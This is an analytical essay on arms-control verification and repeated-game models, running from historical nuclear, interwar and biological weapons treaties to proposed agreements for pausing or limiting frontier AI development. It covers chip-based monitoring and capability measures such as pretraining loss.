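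Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces and at sites of the office responsible for both concealing weapons and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

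Between the world wars, the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship, since these ships took years to build, usually in the open. Nobody could be as confident about aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Inspections could have solved the problem. Allied inspectors had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain refused inspections of its own forces because the inspections would have shown how low its stocks were and given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

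The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty when they negotiated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the arrangement good enough and signed the treaty.

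Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from comparing similar cases. The interwar powers limited ships but not aircraft, although the governments and their quarrels were the same. The comparison of the two missile negotiations is weaker, because the Soviet leadership changed between them. The new leaders decided that their generals' objections to inspections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military secrets. A government may judge the risks of inspection to be lower partly because it wants a treaty.

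The tapes are good evidence of what Saddam feared, but Coe and Vaynman also claim that safe inspections would have avoided the war. This is doubtful, since a government that was working to overthrow him might have wanted more than his disarmament. They also note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of this arms racing better inspection methods could have prevented.

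AI development has several of the features that make inspections risky. Training a prohibited model can look much like permitted computation, and data centres may also hold trade secrets and military work. If Coe and Vaynman are right, an AI agreement will need something like the missile sensor, which lets inspectors check one fact and reveals little else.

### An AI pause that runs out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, combines the cost of monitoring with the response window in a model of a 36-month pause in frontier AI development. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 3.2 for a successful secret breakout, R = 2.5 for mutual restraint, P = 1.0 for a race and S = 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

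These numbers come from assumptions about what governments want. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if both advance or both pause. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each therefore gets 90% of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for half of the control), minus 0.2, or 2.5.

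The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the monthly rate at which monitors would discover a secret programme. If the follower accepts, both countries' payoffs fall by 27 × m. Each country then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances, the monitors find out within a response window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the country that advanced gets 3.2.

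Deterrence requires the chance of timely discovery to be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The lowest level of monitoring that achieves this is

m = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, this is about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the monitors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of success. Countries comply anyway, because a country that cheats risks losing 1.5 points to gain 0.7.

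The countries will accept monitoring only as long as the agreement remains better than a race. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so they will accept a monitoring level of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that level, monitoring deters a breach only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply and the visible gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up with the paused leader sooner.

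| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed, in findings per month | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breach, but it would leave each country with a lower payoff than the 1.0 it gets from a race.

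### How much the date depends on the assumptions

The date in Gan's example moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
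| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement still holds at month 31.8. By then the pause has only about four months left, so the leader will restart as planned before a secret programme could catch up. The response window is still long enough then for the cheaper monitoring to deter a breach.

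Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, which reduces the temptation to cheat and raises the amount they will pay for monitoring. More computing power for the follower has the opposite effect. If the follower had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement would be possible only with cheaper monitoring.

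Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and says that no evidence guides the assumptions about how much governments value survival and control. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If a successful breakout were worth 5 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 62.5% chance of discovery. The countries would then need a window of almost 18 months, so the agreement could not start. The 32% chance required under the original inputs is enough only for a government with those payoffs. If the parties wanted to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10%, in case a government was more reckless than they thought, monitoring would reduce each party's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what they gain from the agreement.

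The payoffs are also based on lower risks of catastrophe than Gan's own simulation of AI development, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed pause only 2.3%. With these figures, a country that discovered a breach early in the pause would rather let its rival advance than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart isn't credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous, so the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a scenario where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is worth less and holds for only the first few days.

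Another assumption is that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats for all 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The breakout therefore succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it as a weapon.

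The dates therefore don't show how long a real pause would last. The mechanism is more convincing because it assumes only that the means of cheating improve while the agreement stays the same. It suggests that the parties should require faster detection each year, or limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. Gan also leaves out renewals, and the prospect of renewal could make the agreement last longer.

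### Should chips report violations or prevent them?

Hardware attached to AI chips might make monitoring cheaper. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss one proposed device in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, and could certify what the chip had computed without revealing everything else in the data centre, or stop the chip from running prohibited work.

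Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that use the device in these two ways. Under a verification agreement, the chips only report, and governments respond to violations themselves. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips block prohibited work, and changing the rules requires cryptographic signatures from all or most of the parties.

Their model gives mutual cooperation a value of 1 and winning an AI race a value of U, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability D, and the first country to defect otherwise wins with probability W, cooperation is stable when

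U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cooperation is stable as long as the first to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cooperation is stable even when the first to defect is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold for that risk as 1/U, where U is the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U, which is one third when winning is worth 1.5.

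The agreements differ mainly in W, because they give a defector different head starts. Under a verification agreement, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it learns of the breach, since its chips don't enforce them, so W should stay fairly close to one half. A ruleset makes sudden defection harder, but a country that secretly finds a way around the rules can race while they still restrict its rival's chips, which may take months to unlock.

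Gan's model gives an idea of how much this delay could matter. The follower's catch-up time has to cover both the 6.9-month window and the time needed to restart. Catch-up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, so the agreement cannot begin if unlocking the chips takes more than about five months.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification agreements are probably more stable, unless a country could win or cause a catastrophe within hours of breaking the rules. In that case, even an immediate response would be too late, and only chips that prevented the breach would help. They consider that scenario implausible at present. Verification agreements also leave both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if one collapsed, an especially fast race could follow. That would be dangerous, but the prospect of it also discourages defection.

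The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which favors cooperation. If defeat were worth 0.3, the limit on W in the first example would fall from 74% to about 68%. But the comparison between the two agreements doesn't depend on the value of defeat, and it applies to any arrangement that restricts what a compliant party can do.

Both agreements also depend on the chips being genuine. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone tampers with 1,000 devices, testers have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them. If someone tampers with 10,000, testers are almost certain to examine at least one. Random testing should therefore expose a large secret project that relies on tampered chips. But it is a poor defence against theft, because copying a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device.

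### What would an AI agreement limit?

Monitors also need something to measure. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to define, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards required before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested using perplexity as the measure, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier that month.

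Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, which developers calculate after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text. A lower loss means better prediction, so for each limit, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough.

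OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.1 below the current loss would have taken four and a half years to reach at the old rate but takes less than eight months at the new one, so a timetable for safeguards based on the earlier trend would have been far too slow.

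In December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

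The figures below show how much loss can fail to measure. They come from a summary of Kaplan's article in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a general index of capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

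A limit on loss could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compares published models that anyone can run. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best published models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, because developers who could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more effort into later stages. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that they could use the time to find better training methods.

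Companies are also hard to compare. Each measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels. A common limit would need a common test on text that no developer had used in training, and somebody would have to run it on the original models, including unreleased internal ones. That brings back the conflict between transparency and security. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that even publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

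Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Cheating would be harder because a developer would have to distort all of them at once, but the parties would have more to argue about. Loss may be more useful as an early warning than as a limit. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how strong a model will be, so sharing it promptly would give rivals and regulators more time to respond.

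## Have nuclear rivals behaved as the models predict?

If nuclear rivals play something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they should answer restraint with restraint and punish cheating roughly in proportion. Their agreements should fail when one side expects the relationship to end soon, or when cheating becomes harder to detect. An arms race is also consistent with the models, because mutual defection is an equilibrium too. A better test is whether governments respond to each other's actions as the cooperative strategies require.

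### Why the superpowers did not limit arms in the 1950s

In May 1955 the Soviet Union made a disarmament proposal that brought it close to agreement with the United States on the main terms of a treaty. A year later it announced a second round of cuts in its own forces. A government playing tit for tat would have reciprocated, but the United States did not, and the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found evidence in declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time.

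Evangelista concludes that the game was Deadlock, in which a player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If a race is worth 3 per round to a player and mutual restraint only 2, no amount of patience will produce restraint, because the threat of a race can't deter a player who prefers one. Evangelista traces these preferences to domestic pressure for arms, which models leave out when they treat a government as a single player.

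Fearon instead interprets the same documents as evidence of a failure of bargaining. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort" to match American military output, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. On this view, the United States would have signed a treaty, but only on better terms.

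In the running example, a state can accept a treaty worth 2 per round now, or race for 1 per round until its rival accepts one that gives the state 4. At a discount factor δ of 0.9, waiting is better if the rival gives in within ten years. The first treaty limiting the superpowers' long-range missiles came 17 years after Dulles's memo. Waiting that long would have been worth 15 points, compared with 20 for accepting at once, even if the terms had been as good as Dulles hoped.

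Dulles's memo supports Fearon's reading, since it treats military strength as something to trade. But the American military chiefs may have had Deadlock preferences even if Eisenhower and Dulles did not. Evangelista argues that the chiefs could block concessions. Fearon replies that they had no formal veto, although their testimony could influence Congress.

A third explanation is that neither side could have checked whether the other was complying. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected inspectors to spy. When the American envoy Averell Harriman said they would not, Khrushchev answered that a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese. The refusal was an obstacle, but Dulles did little to remove it. According to Fearon, he supported Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control.

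Detection mattered more once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a deal. After arguing for six years about inspections for a ban on all nuclear tests, they settled in 1963 for a ban that left out underground tests. Each could easily see whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own tests. Satellites later let each side check whether the other was keeping to missile limits, and the main disputes in negotiating those limits were about which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

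Deadlock need not be permanent. Downs and colleagues compared unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways to slow an arms race, drawing on examples from races that had not ended in war. They found that reciprocity fails under Deadlock but that linking arms control to another issue may help. Suppose each state gets 3 when both build, 2 when both show restraint and 5 when it alone builds. If each also gains 2 from trade that continues only while both show restraint, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each, and grim trigger can sustain it if δ is at least one half.

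Their examples can suggest how rivals slow a race, but not how often each method works. Learning what prevents war would also require examining races that ended in it. Whether a race counts as ending "without war" also depends on the date chosen for its end. They cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight such races, which dates the end of the Anglo-German race to 1912 and the end of the race between Japan and the United States to 1922, in both cases before the rivals went to war.

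### Did the superpowers respond in kind?

Statistical studies can use far more observations than a few negotiations provide. Researchers code reported events, such as threats, visits and agreements, on a scale from hostile to cooperative, then test whether one government's behaviour follows the other's.

In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff compared American and Soviet behaviour over the 504 months from 1948 to 1989. They measured each side's net cooperation by weighting events by intensity and subtracting the hostile ones from the cooperative ones. After allowing for the tendency of Soviet behaviour to persist from month to month, they found that when American net cooperation rose by 10 points, Soviet net cooperation was about 2.4 points higher in the same month. The estimate is more than eight times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

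They also estimated the link separately for each American presidency. In the table, a value of 1 would mean that Soviet behaviour changed by one point for every one-point change in American behaviour.

| President | Months | Soviet change per point of American change | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman | 60 | 0.56 | Yes |
| Eisenhower | 96 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Kennedy | 35 | 0.39 | No |
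| Johnson | 61 | 0.03 | No |
| Nixon | 68 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ford | 28 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Carter | 48 | 0.11 | No |
| Reagan | 96 | 0.46 | Yes |

These figures probably overstate reciprocity, because a summit counts as cooperation by both sides in the same month even though neither is responding to the other. Evidence that one side's behaviour followed the other's would be more convincing, but Schneider and colleagues found an effect of the previous month's American behaviour only under Reagan.

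Other studies disagree about how much reciprocity there was. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) reproduces a table of earlier studies of the superpowers, some of which also cover China. Four found general reciprocity, five found partial reciprocity, and four found none. At least two of those that found none dealt with military spending or arms races. Governments may therefore have matched each other's diplomacy more closely than each other's weapons, which are the subject of arms control models.

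Part of what looks like a slow response is probably habit. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, found a fairly stable mixture of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine in all three countries. Crescenzi and colleagues describe later work by Goldstein that found a similar pattern between the United States and China, with each side returning less than it received. Goldstein also calculated that partial retaliation works nearly as well as full retaliation when states care enough about the future. In the running example with δ at 0.9, a state can deter cheating by retaliating against about three quarters of defections.

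The two sides also differed in how readily they retaliated. *The Limits of Reciprocity* covers 1948 to 1991 and concludes that, for long periods, the United States let many hostile Soviet acts pass while the Soviet Union was less tolerant. A stronger state may be able to ignore small challenges. Patchen and Boqumil, in *Comparative Reciprocity during the Cold War*, found signs that each side compared its own recent behaviour with its rival's before responding. That is closer to contrite tit for tat, in which a player considers who offended first, than to copying the rival's last move.

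The largest change in Soviet behaviour had little to do with reciprocity. Schneider and colleagues estimate that Soviet net cooperation rose by about 35 points when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and stayed higher. No other change of Soviet leader had a lasting effect. A starting date of December 1984, when Gorbachev was already prominent, fits the data almost as well. Repeated-game models can explain how leaders respond to given payoffs, but not why a new leader values them differently.

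### How governments responded to cheating

Three treaties show how the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, dealt with suspected breaches.

| Treaty | What it limited | Main breach or alleged breach | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Russian cruise missile | United States withdrew in 2019 |
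| New START, in force from 2011 | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Russia stopped sharing data in 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

The US response to the Krasnoyarsk radar fits both tit for tat and grim trigger poorly. The Soviet Union worked on the radar in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and many Americans wanted to leave existing treaties or settle Soviet violations before agreeing to anything new. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the United States instead stayed in the ABM Treaty and negotiated two more treaties. The two governments resolved the violations only in 1989. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited, not to punish cheating.

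One reason states are patient is that a treaty can be useful even when the other side breaks some of its rules. Egel and Vaynman cite the later Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010 but still used information from the flights to respond to Russian actions in Ukraine in 2014. It can also be rational to overlook small breaches when evidence is uncertain. But an analyst who decides only afterward which breaches were small can make the theory fit almost any response.

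The end of the INF Treaty looks more like punishment. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew five years later. The withdrawal freed both sides from the limits, as grim trigger would, but much more slowly. Egel and Vaynman note that withdrawal is the usual punishment for a serious breach and that it destroys the whole agreement. Since 1972, treaties between the two countries have therefore included joint commissions to deal with smaller problems.

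New START gives the clearest example of tit for tat, though the retaliation was limited. The treaty allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine and stopped sending the data and notifications that the treaty required. The United States then stopped sending its own, but the limits on deployed weapons largely held. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes American reports that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024 but did not exceed it on a large scale.

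The simplest models would predict more cheating with less monitoring and a known end date. One explanation for the restraint is that satellites and other intelligence could still detect a large build-up. Another is that both governments had planned their new weapons around the limits and would have needed time and money to exceed them. The rivalry would also continue after the treaty expired, so neither side was approaching a true last round.

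The suspension also shows that linking issues can work against arms control. Downs and colleagues saw linkage as a way to create mutual gains where none existed, but here a dispute over Ukraine ended the exchange of data about nuclear forces. Similarly, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Senate did not ratify SALT II, another arms treaty.

### What has followed New START

In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer was close to a first move in tit for tat, although it included no verification. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Donald Trump told a reporter the offer sounded like a good idea but later declined it. The American government wanted a new agreement that also covered China.

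For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Negotiators who met in the United Arab Emirates the week the last treaty expired agreed that new talks should begin quickly, according to Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). Six months later there was still no dialogue, and a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

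Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the outcome useful but far too little, since the five main nuclear powers have held such a dialogue since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. As of December, the three governments were not negotiating over arms, either in pairs or together.

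Fearon's account of the 1950s applies fairly well here. The United States has again turned down available limits in the hope of a better deal later. But China says it will not join disarmament negotiations for now because its arsenal is much smaller. Larger American and Russian arsenals would give it even less reason to accept a limit, so holding out may make the better deal less likely.

Either side could add warheads fairly quickly, because both removed some from their missiles or kept some in storage. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates of how many more each could deploy.

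| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **Land-based missiles** | Up to 400, some only after several years | About 400 |
| **Submarines** | 400 to 500, over many months | 200 to 300 |
| **Bombers** | Up to 800, many within days or weeks | Hundreds, fairly quickly |

Together, these additions could nearly double both arsenals, though the Federation considers a full increase highly unlikely. Each country could respond before the other had finished, and a few hundred extra warheads would hardly disarm a rival that already has more than a thousand. The response window is therefore wide, which favours restraint.

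But without inspections and data exchanges, it has become harder to tell whether the other side is showing restraint. Planners will rely more on worst-case estimates, and outsiders will find it harder to know whether either side has exceeded the old limits. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are all improving their arsenals and some are expanding them. The models are consistent with either an increase by both sides or continued restraint.

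### Civilian technology in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 adds a reward to the threat of punishment. Countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspections and promise not to acquire them, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament.

In the running example, suppose a member gets 1 extra point per round from this technology until others catch it cheating and cut off its access. Under grim trigger, the lowest δ that sustains compliance falls from 0.5 to 0.4. But the same reactors and skills can help a country build a bomb. If they raise the value of cheating from 5 to 6 points, the threshold returns to 0.5 and the reward no longer helps.

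The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived serious breaches. Egel and Vaynman point out that North Korea's withdrawal did not lead many other states to seek nuclear weapons, and that no state left the treaty when the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran. Iran could end the sanctions by returning to compliance. Such sanctions punish the violator and leave the agreement in place for everyone else, which is difficult when a treaty has only two members.

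A state can comply with an agreement and still lose the benefits it was promised. In 2015, Iran accepted stricter limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The wide membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also does not prove that exchanging technology for restraint works, because many members did not want nuclear weapons, or relied on an ally that had them, and would probably have stayed without them anyway.

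### Could something else explain the treaties?

Domestic political changes may explain some arms control agreements better than reciprocity does. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman identifies about 225 such agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year, and argues that political upheaval makes them more likely. New leaders, unrest or a lost election make a rival less sure what a government wants. A rival that expected cheating may now think an agreement is worth the risk if it includes strict monitoring. A rival that relied on an informal understanding may now want a formal agreement with some exchange of information.

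A state that is unsure whether its rival is honest can gain from an agreement even if it expects the rival to cheat. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a dishonest rival would always defect. Inspections reduce the state's payoff by 0.5 points per round but reveal cheating after one round instead of five. The state should refuse any agreement if it puts the chance that its rival is honest below 9%. Between 9% and about 34%, it does best with an agreement that includes inspections, and above that it does better without them. A new leader who raises the estimate from 5% to 20% can therefore make a treaty with inspections worthwhile.

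Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met with him to discuss how much verification to demand, and disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections would mean. The two leaders signed the treaty that December, which required extensive inspections.

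Unlike simpler accounts that treat Gorbachev as a trustworthy reformer, Vaynman's theory explains why a government might sign an agreement with a rival it doesn't trust. The INF case alone can't show which explanation is right, because Gorbachev brought both uncertainty and a real change of policy. Some political change also precedes almost any treaty, so the theory needs evidence that agreements are less common in periods without upheaval. Vaynman tests this with data on many agreements and reports that upheaval makes them more likely on average.

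Domestic politics can also change a government's choice when its rival has done nothing new. In late 2020, the first Trump administration offered only a short extension of New START, on conditions that Russia rejected. Joe Biden agreed to a full five-year extension two weeks after taking office. A model with a single American player would have to represent this change of policy as a change in that player's payoffs.

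Technology explains other changes, such as the arrival of satellite monitoring and the growing American interest in missile defence. Both are compatible with repeated-game models because they alter detection and payoffs. But they suggest that engineers sometimes have more influence than negotiators over whether an agreement can last.

Nuclear deterrence is a more serious rival explanation, because it can produce restraint without any agreement. If a state can already destroy its enemy after a surprise attack, more warheads may add too little security to justify their cost. The state will then stop building regardless of what its rival does, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. In Fearon's summary, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that the superpowers' treaties did not greatly change either side's arms policies, which would fit this explanation. Deterrence does less to explain why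 both sides kept building for decades after they could destroy each other.

### What can so few treaties prove?

The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START were all between the same two rivals, and each ended after several possible causes had changed at once. Before New START expired, for example, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, China was expanding its arsenal and the United States had changed presidents twice since 2020. Three cases are too few to show which causes mattered most. The monthly data do not solve this problem, because all 504 months come from one relationship and so are not independent tests.

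Good compliance also proves little if governments sign only the treaties they expect they can enforce. If they would keep 40 of 100 possible treaties and sign only those, compliance will be perfect, and a researcher may overlook the 60 that the risk of cheating prevented. A researcher could also blame that risk for too many unsigned treaties, since governments may have left some unsigned because they disagreed about terms or saw no benefit in them.

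Fearon suggests studying whole areas of policy, including those without negotiations, and asking whether leaders thought they were missing large gains because they couldn't enforce a deal. Leaders caught in a prisoner's dilemma should be unhappy about it and look for better ways to monitor each other. Dulles doesn't fit this description, because he wanted to keep racing, but the negotiators who accepted inspections in 1987 come much closer.

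The years after New START may provide better evidence, because the treaty's limits have expired but the rivalry continues. If one side adds warheads and the other soon matches it, reciprocity would be the natural explanation. If the other side does nothing, extra warheads probably matter less than the prisoner's dilemma implies. Researchers would still have to rule out that one or both governments were responding to China.

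## Why has the ban on biological weapons survived without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons, but no international body checks whether they comply. In the running example, a state complies only if a secret breach has at least a 50% chance of being discovered in time. Few people would put the chance that high for a small hidden laboratory, so on this model the ban should have collapsed. Yet the convention has been in force since 1975, and governments have accused only a few members of breaking it. It has 190 members, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

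Membership alone is weak evidence that a state complies with the ban. Without inspections, a state that plans to cheat can join as easily as one that plans to comply, and it gains if others believe its promise.

### A treaty without inspectors

The drafters left out verification on purpose. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (Filippa Lentzos, UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2019) traces the decision to Britain, which proposed the treaty. British officials thought in 1968 that nobody could verify such a ban in the usual sense. Microbes occur in nature and multiply, and the equipment used to make weapons from them also has peaceful uses, so inspectors can't count these weapons as they count missiles.

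Britain proposed instead that the UN Secretary-General investigate any alleged use of biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union replaced this proposal with a right to complain to the Security Council, where they and the other three permanent members can veto an investigation of themselves or their allies. By 2019 no government had asked the Council to investigate a breach.

Members can also call a meeting to discuss a suspected violation. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of a biological attack after insects badly damaged the potato crop in one Cuban province. Both governments were satisfied with the procedure, but it produced no verdict, so other members had no agreed basis for a response.

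From 1994 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and continuous monitoring. The United States ended the talks in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheating and would expose defence and business secrets. If that was right, the protocol failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, which are that inspections reveal enough about cheating and do not reveal too much other information.

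### How much cheating has there been?

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three custodian states, committed the worst known breach. It had worked on biological weapons before 1972, and after signing the treaty it expanded the programme and hid much of it in a nominally civilian organisation. According to UNIDIR, only the Soviet and American programmes are known to have been capable of causing mass casualties or extensive economic harm. Both included industrial production, large field trials and training for troops, but the United States had ended its programme in 1969.

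In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got an account from inside the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the ban.

By 1989 the treaty had been in force for 14 years. In the running example with a discount factor δ of 0.9, retaliation that comes 14 years late deters a breach only if T, the payoff from cheating, is no more than about 3.6, compared with a payoff of 3 for mutual restraint. Even when the United States learned of the Soviet programme, it didn't retaliate by resuming its own or leaving the treaty.

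Other breaches may still be secret. UNIDIR reports that about 25 states are believed to have had an offensive programme in the past century. Most programmes were small and short, and outsiders identified many of them only after they had ended. If each secret programme had an independent 20% chance of exposure within ten years, five such programmes would have about a one in three chance of all staying hidden that long.

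The main official allegations come from the U.S. Department of State's annual compliance report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). According to The Washington Times (2025), the report raises concerns about research in Russia, North Korea and Iran, and describes Chinese military research on biology and toxins that draws on AI and could have military uses.

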